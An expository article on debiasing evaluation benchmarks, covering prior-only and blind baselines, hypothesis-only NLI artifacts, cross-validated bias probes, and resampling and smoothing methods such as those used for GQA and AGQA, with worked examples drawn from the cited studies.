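# Debiased test sets: balancing and resampling so that guessing the usual answer does not pay

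## How skewed answers inflate a test score

A debiased test set is a set of questions chosen so that always guessing the most common answer gives a low score. To test whether a program understands pictures or sentences, researchers ask it thousands of questions and report its accuracy, the share it answers correctly. In most test sets, some answers are correct much more often than others. If "red" is the right answer to nine in ten questions about the colour of an apple, a program can get nine in ten right by always answering "red", without looking at an apple. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s in work on word meanings, and again on a larger scale in visual question answering, where a program receives a photograph and a question about it in ordinary language.

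An *answer prior* is how often each answer is correct for a given kind of question, before anyone looks at the particular case. For the apples it is 90% red, with green and yellow sharing the rest. A *question group* is all the questions of one kind, meaning those that share an item or a template. Test builders have some freedom in defining the groups. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), a test of visual reasoning over 113,000 photographs, puts each question in two groups, so "What color is the apple?" belongs to a broad group of colour questions and a narrow group of apple-colour questions. In other tests, the natural group is every use of one verb, or every question that opens with "How many".

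### What a guesser earns

The *prior-only baseline* is the score of a guesser that sees only which group a question belongs to and always gives that group's most common answer. It takes two numbers per group:

B = Σ_g w_g × m_g

Here w_g is the group's share of the test, m_g is the share of the group's questions that its most common answer gets right, and the sum runs over all groups. A test with 60 apple questions, 90% of them answered "red", and 40 table questions, 70% of them answered "wooden", has B = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. No rule that uses only the group can score above B on that test. A guesser that learned its frequencies from other data may score lower if the most common answers there were different.

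If the whole test counts as one group, B is the score from giving every question the same answer. Splitting a group in two can raise B but never lowers it, because the guesser can still give both halves the same answer. If every question is its own group, B is 100% and uninformative, so the groups have to be ones that a model could plausibly recognise and learn answer frequencies for.

Suppose a model works out the answer to a share k of the questions, whatever that answer is, and gives the usual answer to the rest. Its expected accuracy A is k + (1 − k)B. If B is 50%, a model that works out half the questions scores 75%, which is 25 points more than one that works out none. If B is 90%, the same model scores 95%, only five points more than one that works out none. Accuracy on a skewed test therefore mixes understanding with knowledge of how frequent each answer is. Knowing the frequencies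 is enough to get most of the score, so differences in understanding can affect only the remainder.

Solving the equation for k gives k = (A − B)/(1 − B). Call a question unusual if its correct answer is not the most common one in its group. However the model works, (A − B)/(1 − B) is also the smallest share of the unusual questions that it can have answered correctly if its accuracy is A. For example, a model with 95% accuracy over a baseline of 90% must have answered at least half of them correctly.

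### Balanced overall, skewed inside

Having as many "yes" as "no" answers over the whole test does not by itself stop a guesser from scoring well. If half the questions were about things that are always true and half about things that never are, the totals would be even, but a guesser who knew which were which would score 100%.

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found that answering "yes" every time was right for 68% of yes/no questions on images. They wanted equal totals of "yes" and "no", and they also wanted each particular question to be unbiased. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". A test made of these two openings in equal parts would have a prior-only baseline of 83.5%, although its overall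 skew would look moderate, at 64.5% "yes".

A test of metaphor detection shows the same thing with overall totals that are nearly equal. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) asked whether a language model detects a metaphorical verb (as in "The committee absorbed the cost") from the surrounding sentence or from memory of the verb. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model on which many metaphor detectors build, by training it further on labelled examples. They then drew two evaluation sets from a standard metaphor corpus. The "Exposed" set has ten uses each of 30 verbs that appeared in the fine-tuning data, but in different sentences. The "Held-out" set has twenty uses each of 30 verbs that did not appear in that data.

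The Exposed set is nearly balanced overall, with 147 metaphorical uses out of 300. But Kurtyigit and colleagues chose the verbs to range from mostly metaphorical to mostly literal, and they kept each verb's proportions when they reduced the sets. For example, "face" is metaphorical in nine of its ten sentences, and "try" in one of ten.

| Verbs in the Exposed set | Metaphorical uses | Correct if one always gives the verb's majority label |
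|---|---|---|
| Ten that lean metaphorical ("face", "consider") | 75 of 100 | 75 |
| Ten mixed ("run", "see") | 48 of 100 | 56 |
| Ten that lean literal ("meet", "try") | 24 of 100 | 76 |
| All 30 | 147 of 300 | 207 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the paper's per-verb percentages and is not a result the paper reports. A lookup table of each verb's majority label gets 207 of 300 right (69%), while always answering "literal" gets 153 (51%). Checking only the overall balance of labels would not reveal this 18-point gap.

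The model scored an F1 of .817 on the exposed verbs and .672 on the held-out ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's "metaphorical" answers are right) and recall (how many of the metaphorical uses it finds), so it can't be compared directly with the lookup table's 69% accuracy. Kurtyigit and colleagues compare it with a coin-flipper's .500, but that baseline is too low, since answering "metaphorical" every time earns about .66 on either set. The held-out score is barely above that. The printed precision and recall convert to an accuracy of about 83% on the exposed verbs and 72% on the held-out ones, where a constant answer gets 50%. This larger margin shows that the model does use information from the sentence, even for verbs whose labels it never saw. On the exposed verbs, though, it beats the lookup table by 14 points, and the formula guarantees that it is right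 on only about 45% of the uses that go against their verb's usual label.

Metaphor researchers had used such a table before. The "lexical baseline" in *Neural Metaphor Detection in Context* (2018) labels a word metaphorical if most of its uses in the training data were labeled metaphorical. It reached 76.4% accuracy on verbs from the same corpus, where roughly 70% of uses are literal.

### Word senses and "How many"

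Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. Its test examples fall naturally into groups, one per word. In *Distinguishing Word Senses in Untagged Text*, Pedersen and Bruce (1997) compared three unsupervised methods, which sort sentences into clusters without any labelled examples, on 13 words. They also reported the score of a "majority classifier" that gives every occurrence the word's most frequent sense. Averaged over the 13 words, the majority classifier scored 73% and the best method scored 66%. Wherever the main sense made up more than 68% of the uses, the methods did worse than the majority classifier. For "last", which has one sense in 94% of its uses, the best method was right 91% of the time, less often than if it had always chosen that sense. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because they had no labels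 to show which sense was most frequent.

Pedersen and Bruce's results for "interest" show how much the margin over the majority guess depends on the mix of answers. In an earlier experiment with the word's three senses in equal numbers, they had beaten that guess by 36 points, with an accuracy of about 69%. In the 1997 sample, where the main sense covered 59% of uses, their best average was 65%, only six points above the guess. The features and the sample had also changed somewhat, but the margin shrank mostly because the majority guess scored higher. *Exploring automatic word sense disambiguation with decision lists and the Web* found a related pattern for a method that, unlike theirs, learned from labelled text. It scored higher on words with a dominant sense but beat the most-frequent-sense guess mainly on words without one, so it had often learned least beyond sense frequency on the words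 where it scored highest.

Always guessing the most frequent sense still beats some current models. It scored 61.6% on a corrected test of 4,861 items in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 58.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, which knowledge of frequencies alone cannot explain, because even if it got every frequent-sense item right, it must also have solved at least 88% of the others. Philippov and colleagues instead shuffled the candidate senses, which their prompt normally lists from most to least frequent. The score for always picking the first option fell from 61.6% to 25.2%, while the five models they re-ran lost 0.23 points on average. This rules out a habit of picking the top of the list, but the models could still be using sense frequencies remembered from training. The 88% figure is better evidence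 against that explanation.

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a visual question answering dataset, with three free-form questions for each of about 200,000 photographs, and reported how well guessing scored on it. Answering "yes" to everything scored 29.7%, giving the most common answer for each question type scored 37.5%, and the best model scored 57.8%. (An answer gets full credit if at least three of ten people gave it, so these scores are not simply the percentage of questions answered correctly.) The model's 20-point lead over the per-type guess was very uneven. On questions with a number for an answer, it scored 36.8% and the guess scored 35.8%, so a model could get the best counting score of the time while hardly counting. Goyal and colleagues report that "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions beginning "How many", and "tennis" to 41% of those beginning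 "What sport is".

Newer tests also have skewed answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that "2" is the answer to over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video. Guessing based only on the answer frequencies of each task scores 34.0% on the test.

### Where the skew comes from

Some of the skew in answers reflects the world. Tomatoes are mostly red and tables mostly wooden, as Hudson and Manning remark, so any representative sample of photographs will have the same skew. A model can learn this kind of prior from almost any source, including text unrelated to the test.

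People add more skew when they collect the questions. The workers who wrote the VQA questions could see the photograph, and someone who asks whether it contains a clock tower has usually just seen one. Goyal and colleagues calculate that answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a", without looking at the picture, gives 87% accuracy. The choice of source text also skews word senses. In Pedersen and Bruce's sentences, which came from the *Wall Street Journal*, "common" had the sense it has in "common stock" 84% of the time, and "concern" meant a business firm 64% of the time. These figures describe that newspaper better than they describe English. A model learns this sort of skew when its training data was produced the same way as the test, as it usually is.

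The rest is due to chance in a finite sample. If English uses a verb metaphorically exactly half the time, the more common label will cover, on average, 62% of ten randomly drawn sentences and 54% of a hundred. A lookup table built from the test's own answers will therefore tend to show some skew even for verbs that have none in the language as a whole. This probably explains part of the 69% in the metaphor example, where the 60% for "design" is based on only ten sentences. Brown and colleagues add that question templates and human filtering can also give a released test its own quirks. Data from elsewhere may not share these quirks, so an auditor may have to look for them in the test's own questions.

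Counts alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Brown and colleagues report that in CV-Bench, another visual test, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, while a bookcase is the nearer object in none of its 42. Books do tend to sit in front of bookcases, but the question template and the selection of photographs could also have contributed. The cause matters to a builder deciding whether to collect new pictures or just drop some questions.

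Before repairing a test, builders need to know how high a score a shortcut can earn. The simplest measure is the prior-only baseline, but they also train models on part of the input, such as the question without the picture. The cheapest repair is *resampling*, which keeps or drops existing questions until the answer frequencies in each group match a chosen target. GQA uses a mild form called *smoothing*, which makes the answer frequencies more even but keeps their order. *Reweighting* keeps every question but counts rare answers more in the score. Builders who can pay for new questions can add *matched pairs*, two nearly identical questions with different correct answers, so the same guess cannot be right for both. Others build *changed-prior tests*, whose answer frequencies deliberately differ from those of the training data, or use *pruning*, which removes the questions that a simple trained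 guesser answers most easily. Multiple-choice tests need separate treatment because models can also guess from the position and wording of the options. Most of these repairs remove questions or cost money, some remove whole kinds of question, and a repair that lowers every model's score may still leave the models in the same order.

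## Measuring how far a shortcut gets

The prior-only baseline assumes a guesser who knows only the usual answer for each group. Models can learn much more than that from the wording of a question, so test builders also measure a *partial-input baseline*, the score of a model that never receives the part of the input that the test should require. If the missing part is an image or a video, researchers call the model "blind". The result depends a good deal on which guesser the builder tries. Agrawal and colleagues tried several on the original VQA questions:

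| Who or what answers | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Usual answer for the question type | 37.5 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 9.4 |
| People who see only the question | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| Model trained on questions without images | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Model trained on questions with images | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The first two rows need only an answer key. The second also detects skews inside a group, but it misses anything that depends on the rest of the wording. Here the questions were grouped by their opening words, which raised the score on yes/no questions only from 70.8 to 71.0. A model that read the whole question without seeing the picture reached 78.4, about two points below the model that had the picture. Over all questions, the best model beat the per-type guess by 20 points, and the model without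 the picture beat it by 13.

People who saw only the question scored about ten points lower than the blind model, though the comparison is rough because they answered a different portion of the questions. The model, a small neural network from 2015, had trained on thousands of VQA answers that the people had not seen, though the people surely knew more about the world. On questions beginning "Is there", the blind model scored 86.5 and the people 72.5, probably because the model had learned how rarely VQA's question writers asked about absent things.

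### Taking the image away from a finished model

The easiest partial-input test to run needs no training. The builder takes an existing model, deletes the image and asks the question as before. This detects questions that a model can answer from what it learned in training. On the 960 visual questions in *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57–94% with the image and 49–60% without it. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran four leading models of late 2025 on six image and video tests and found that, on average, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images or videos.

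A ratio like that gives credit for luck. On a test with two options per question, a model that scores 65% with the image and 52% without it keeps 80% of its accuracy, although its blind answers hardly beat a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) therefore subtracts chance from both scores:

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind and a_image are the two accuracies and c is the score from picking options at random. In the example, ρ is 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13. The correction can make a large difference. For one small model, the raw ratios were similar on BLINK, a visual perception test, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams (0.83 and 0.85), but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. The 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report is a raw ratio, so it overstates how much of the models' skill remained without images.

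The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 in two ways: they either left the image out without comment, or told the model it was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three tests when they asked for a guess. They infer that the model uses hidden cues only when it proceeds as if it had an image. That explanation is speculative, but a test builder who relies only on the request to guess may well underestimate the shortcut.

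Refusals distort the score in the same direction. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of questions without images, compared with 10.3% with them. If the scorer counts those replies as wrong, the test looks harder to guess than it is.

A finished model may also never have learned the patterns in the particular test, and no prompt can fix that. Language researchers showed how large the resulting error can be.

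### Hypothesis-only models

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The program must choose one of three labels. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment because it is definitely true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled neutral because it may or may not be true. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label.

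In 2018 two groups trained models to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI, a large NLI dataset built on photo captions, it labelled 67.0% of hypotheses correctly, while always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

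The cause was how crowd workers had written the sentences. They received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. To contradict a caption about some activity, they often wrote that the person was sleeping. To write a neutral sentence, they added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. An audit of answer frequencies by premise would not have revealed these habits, because each premise came with one hypothesis for each label.

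Testing models without first training them on hypotheses alone could also have missed the problem. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models trained for NLI on both sentences, on MultiNLI with the premises removed. All three scored about 35%, no better than the majority label, and the paper treats this as a sign that they do not exploit the artifacts. But fastText had reached 54% on the same task after training on hypotheses alone. The three models had never learned to handle a missing premise, so we can infer little from their scores about the dataset or about how they use a hypothesis when the premise is present.

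Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on each of ten NLI datasets. It did better than always guessing the majority label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset, which other researchers had converted from annotations of who did what in a sentence, it scored 86.6%, above the best result reported at the time (80.6%). On the other four, it learned to give the majority label every time.

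One of those four was SICK, which has about 10,000 sentence pairs. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) later trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, which is about fifty times larger, and tested it on SICK, where it reached an AUC of 0.625. AUC measures how well a model ranks examples, where 0.5 is chance, so it can reveal a signal too weak to change the accuracy. SICK therefore contained a usable pattern, although a model trained on SICK's own hypotheses had not benefited from it.

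Training on separate data can also help a model score well on image tests without the images. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, without being given the X-rays, it outscored every leading image model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Builders should withhold each part of the input in turn, because the shortcut may be in either the text or the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) audits tests of whether a model can detect unanswerable questions. In one test, a probe given only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because the builders had used templates to make the unanswerable ones. In another, a probe given only the image was perfect because masking parts of the image had left traces.

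### Training on the test set

Many newer tests come without training data, and data from elsewhere may lack the quirks of the released questions. Brown and colleagues therefore urge builders to train a blind model on the test itself before they release it. Their Test-set Stress-Test relies on k-fold cross-validation, a standard way to let a model learn from a dataset without grading it on examples it has already seen. They set k to 5:

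1. Split the test questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers of four folds.
3. Let it answer the fifth fold, and record a bias score s(x) for each question x. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it is a partial credit that grows as the model's number gets closer to the right one.
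4. Start again from the original model with another fold held out, until every question has a score.

A high s(x) can have two causes. Asked for the size of a dishwasher in a room it can't see, the model may have learned the answer from other dishwasher questions in the test, or it may have known how big dishwashers are all along. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues also score the model before any fine-tuning (its zero-shot score) and subtract:

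Δ = average over x of [s(x) after fine-tuning − s(x) before fine-tuning]

On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding in video, Δ was 17.9 points, with the score rising from about 25 to about 43. The original model scored below simple frequency guessing, which gets 34.0, so a builder who tested only the untrained model would have thought the questions fairly safe. On CV-Bench, Δ was a conservative 13.1 points. Before fine-tuning, the model often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave such replies chance credit. Counting them as wrong would have raised Δ to about 18.4, but part of that gain would have come from learning the answer format. Reruns with other fold assignments gave values from 13 to 18.

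On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with figures, fine-tuning instead lowered the blind score by 0.7 points, so the model learned nothing useful from the other questions. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the figures, which Brown and colleagues attribute to knowledge from its original training. The subtraction can't separate knowledge of the subjects from memory of leaked MMMU questions, because both would be present before fine-tuning. The null result is also rather weak, because each copy of the model had about 720 of the 900 questions to learn from, and Brown and colleagues themselves treat a small Δ as a lower bound.

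A drawback of subtraction is that Δ leaves out any shortcut that matches what the model had already learned, since the zero-shot score includes it. A builder who wants every question to require the image should look at the full blind score as well as Δ.

A probe that trains on the test may not exaggerate the danger much, even though no honest developer would train that way. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other scenes, and fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its blind score on VSI-Bench rose by 18.8 points, to 44.7. The two experiments used different models, but the gains are close enough to suggest that most of what the probe learned from the test can also be learned from other questions.

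### A simpler probe, and questions that share a scene

Fine-tuning a language model five times takes effort, and the result doesn't show which patterns the model found. Brown and colleagues also built a faster probe from a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs are simple features, such as the object that a question names and how often that object was the right answer in the training folds. These features can expose skews such as the frequent "2" in VSI-Bench's counting questions and the nearby books in CV-Bench. On questions about an object's size, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for the frequency baseline. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so the average is nearly always a good answer. *Judging by the cover* uses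 even fewer features, only six, to audit TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Hand-made features can leak the answer they are supposed to predict. For example, computing how often a question's correct answer is correct for its pair of objects requires looking up that answer first. Brown and colleagues exclude such features from the scores they report, and suggest checking for them by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and making sure that no feature changes.

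A subtler leak arises when several questions concern the same scene. Some VSI-Bench questions are about the order in which objects appear in a video. If a training question reveals that the lamp comes before the sofa, the forest can use this to answer another question about the same video. The forest scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench with random folds, but 38.8 when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold. Most of the loss was in the order questions. So nearly half of the forest's nine-point margin over frequency guessing came from facts about particular scenes, which a model could use only if it had seen other answers about those scenes. Grouping by image made little difference on CV-Bench (56.1 against 55.7), and the language model's gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results for both kinds of fold.

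The total is more dependable than the scores of single questions. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, the two models' rankings of questions by learned gain had a Spearman correlation of only 0.58 and shared about 60% of their top thousand questions. Deleting questions by score, as Brown and colleagues do in Iterative Bias Pruning, will therefore produce a somewhat different test depending on which model is the probe.

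### A low score does not certify a test

Even when cross-validation gives it every chance to learn, a blind model will miss a shortcut that needs a little of the input it cannot see. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with datasets they built to be trivial to solve.

In the first, they copied each SNLI hypothesis three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of the label. A model that sees only hypotheses can't beat chance, because identical sentences have conflicting labels. A model that sees the premise simply reads the answer off. Testing with premises alone would expose this trick, so in the second dataset they hid the label in both sentences. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair determined the label:

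| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. Knowing only one of the code words therefore leaves three equally likely labels, but someone who knows both can look up the answer without understanding English. Both partial-input baselines would score at chance, even though the test requires no inference.

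Milder versions of such a dataset do occur by accident. On the real SNLI, a BERT classifier scored 70.1% from hypotheses alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Feng and colleagues then gave the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its score rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions it had previously failed. For example, given the extra word "camera", it correctly marked "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. The training data contained similar cases in which a child was smiling at a camera, so the model could answer correctly without seeing the part of the premise that mentioned the smile.

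Shortcuts of this kind are common in visual question answering. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the training half of VQA v2, the revised VQA dataset, for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question and objects in the image. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right on 98% of 667 training questions and 99% of 291 new ones, but it fails when the question is about a field in the background where the sport is soccer. About 90% of the 1.1 million rules they found combine words with objects, so no question-only model can use them. The total is inflated because many rules are near-copies of each other, but for 92% of the questions the most reliable rule that applied was a combined one. It is debatable whether the tennis rule is cheating, since it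 requires recognising a racket, but it ignores everything else in the image and a blind test would not detect it.

Feng and colleagues compare running a partial-input baseline to testing a single hypothesis. The baseline can confirm one suspected shortcut. A builder who finds nothing has ruled out only that shortcut, and only as far as the chosen model was able to learn it. Listing every possible shortcut in advance isn't feasible.

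### A high score does not condemn a question

A model sometimes passes a visual task by luck, without seeing the picture or video. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each with the pictures and videos removed. It passed 67 at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts. One task asks whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model said no, which happened to be right. If the builders had deleted every task the model passed at least once, most of the deleted tasks would have been sound.

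Degtiarev and colleagues show how to allow for such coincidences. They audited MMStar, a visual test whose builders had removed questions that blind language models could answer. On 303 of its 1,500 questions (20.2%), three models had exactly the same average accuracy with and without the image. The researchers then shuffled the blind results among the questions, so that any remaining match was accidental, and still found matches on 17.0%. Most of the 303 questions are not guessable. Every model got 164 of them wrong both with and without the image, and all three models answered correctly without the image on only 26.

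Other blind successes come from knowledge of the world. In the dataset on which Poliak and colleagues beat the published record, the task is to judge whether a participant in an event was sentient. Their model correctly guessed that "experts" were and "the campaign" wasn't. They consider this a different category of bias from giveaway words, since a competent reader would make the same guess. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect, because the fault lies in the mix of examples. A question about a red apple is fine, but the test also needs questions about green ones.

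A model may also infer the missing question from the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options to science questions without the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance is about 25%. The researchers read 180 of the models' reasoning traces and found some shallow tricks, such as picking the messiest number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. The traces may not reflect how the models chose, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in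 training. If the traces are accurate, though, some of this success comes from the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

When a model uses knowledge of the subject to answer a question without seeing all of it, how much that weakens the test depends on what the builder wants the score to measure. Reconstructing a science question from its answer options takes knowledge of science, so a science test loses little by keeping such questions. Answering a question about an X-ray without the X-ray may take real medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can read X-rays.

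A full model may not use a shortcut even if a blind model can. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected SNLI examples that a simple model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably with the help of giveaway words. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label, so a model that relied on the hypothesis alone would now be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the original SNLI with its artifacts, was right on 76–90% of the rewritten examples for five of the six possible label changes, and on 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment.

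## Resampling answers within groups of similar questions

Resampling makes a test more even by leaving out some of its questions. The builder needs no new pictures or annotators, only a pool with questions to spare. There are four steps:

1. Sort the questions into groups.
2. Count how often each answer is correct in each group.
3. Choose a target, which is the share that each answer should have in the finished test.
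4. Go through the pool and keep each question with a probability that depends on its answer.

Statisticians call step 4 rejection sampling. If an answer a has share p(a) in the group and should end up with share q(a), its keep-probability is

k(a) = c × q(a) / p(a)

where c is the same for every answer in the group. The builder makes c as large as possible without pushing any probability above 1, so every question survives whose answer is scarcest relative to its target. The constant c is then also the expected share of the group that remains.

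Suppose a pool has 100 questions about the colour of apples, of which 80 have the answer "red", 15 "green" and 5 "yellow". Under *full equalisation*, each answer has a target share of one third. The ratio q/p is about 0.42 for red, 2.2 for green and 6.7 for yellow, so c is 0.15. The builder keeps every "yellow" question, one in three "green" questions and one in sixteen "red" questions. About five of each remain, and always answering "red" scores about 33% instead of 80%.

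Random draws rarely match the target exactly. In about one run in four, either fewer than three or more than seven red-apple questions would remain. A builder who wants exact numbers can instead delete a fixed number of randomly chosen questions for each answer.

Full equalisation discards many questions because it cuts every answer down to the count of the rarest one. A group with three answers keeps only three times the rarest answer's share of the questions, or 15% here. If the pool also had one question about a brown apple, only four questions would be left, one for each answer.

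*CLEVR* (2016), a test with computer-generated images, has nearly equal answer frequencies in each of its 90 families of questions. This was possible because a program wrote the questions and could always generate more. However, a program can't always generate enough questions for every answer. In one setting of *GridVQA-X* (2026), "1" is still the answer to 37.2% of the counting questions, because a grid has little room for several objects that all meet a complicated spatial condition.

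### Smoothing in GQA

Test builders who use real photographs can't add yellow apples when the photographs show too few, so for GQA, Hudson and Manning made the answers more even without making them equal. They generated the questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. Each question comes with a small program. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program finds the white table, then the apple on it, then the apple's colour. Hudson and Manning used these programs to sort 22 million questions automatically into the broad and narrow groups, which they call global and local.

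The smoothing pass works on one group at a time:

1. Rank the answers from most to least common.
2. Treat the most common answer as the "head" and all the others as the "tail". If the head has more than b times as many questions as the tail, delete head questions at random until it doesn't.
3. Move the boundary down by one answer, so that the head contains the two most common answers, and delete again. Continue down the list.
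4. Throughout, keep the ratio of each answer's count to that of the next more common answer between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum prevents a common answer from becoming rarer than the one below it.

For the apples, suppose that b is 2 and the maximum ratio is one half. Red first falls from 80 questions to 40, twice the 20 others. When green joins the head, the bound would require cutting red and green to 10 questions together, but the ratio limit stops the deletion at 20 red and 10 green. With the 5 yellow apples, 35 questions remain, and always answering "red" scores 57%. With a maximum ratio of 0.9, the same procedure would end with nearly equal counts of about 7, 6 and 5. A builder can therefore use the maximum ratio to choose how much of the original skew to keep.

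Hudson and Manning smoothed the global groups first and then the local ones. They also reduced the number of questions of some types and removed questions that were too similar to others. Smoothing and these other steps together cut the set from 22.7 million questions to 1.7 million.

They report that the entropy of the answers rose by 72%. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, and for shares p(a) it equals −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a). In the apple example it is 0.88 bits for the original pool, 1.38 after smoothing and 1.58 after full equalisation. It depends on the whole distribution, however, while a guesser needs only the most common answer, so a large rise in entropy does not say how much guessing still earns. The scores give a better idea:

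| Who or what answers GQA questions | All | Open questions | Two-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer of the global group | 28.9 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| Most common answer of the local group | 31.3 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Model without the image | 41.1 | 22.7 | 61.9 |
| Best model with the image | 54.1 | 38.9 | 71.2 |
| People | 89.3 | 87.4 | 91.2 |

These model scores are from 2019 and are now outdated. *ReasonVQA* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 65.0 on GQA for a newer model, mPLUG-Owl3. The guessing scores still matter because they show what the balancing achieved.

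Knowing the subject of a question helped little, as the local guess beat the global one by only 2.4 points overall. The blind model, which answered without the image, beat the local guess by almost ten points. Some of that gap comes from questions such as "Is it red or blue?", where the most common colour in the group may not be one of the two options. The local guess scored 26.6 on such questions, while the blind model, which could read the options, scored 57.2. But the blind model also led by 5.7 points on open questions, so it must have found clues in the wording that the groups did not capture.

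Hudson and Manning balanced the questions before splitting them into training and test sets, so the models also trained on smoothed answers and had a weaker skew to learn. If the models had trained on the original 22 million questions, they would have relied more on guessing the usual answer, which might have lowered their test scores more.

### Caps, greedy selection and repeated rounds

In *AGQA*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2021) adapted the GQA method to questions about 9,600 short videos of people at home. For questions with two possible answers, they deleted cases of the more common answer until both were equally frequent. For open questions, they repeated the head-and-tail pass with lower and lower values of b, until the most common fifth of the answers covered at most 30% of the questions. They chose this limit by trial, looking for the smoothest result they could get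 without deleting more than 90% of the questions.

The procedure resamples answers at two levels, first for each broad type of reasoning and then for each narrow category, such as all questions about what someone held first. The limit suits groups with many answers. In a group with five answers, it holds the most common one to 30%, but in a group with three, the most common one always has at least a third. The procedure ignores the rarest answers, up to 5% of the group in total, to avoid the errors they would cause. It deletes any group that has only one possible answer.

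Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also balance how often a time phrase changes the answer. Adding "before washing a dish" to "What did they put down last?" usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a model could ignore the phrase. They delete questions until such phrases change the answer about half the time. In a final round, they remove more questions so that open questions make up at least half of the test, while preserving the answer shares already set.

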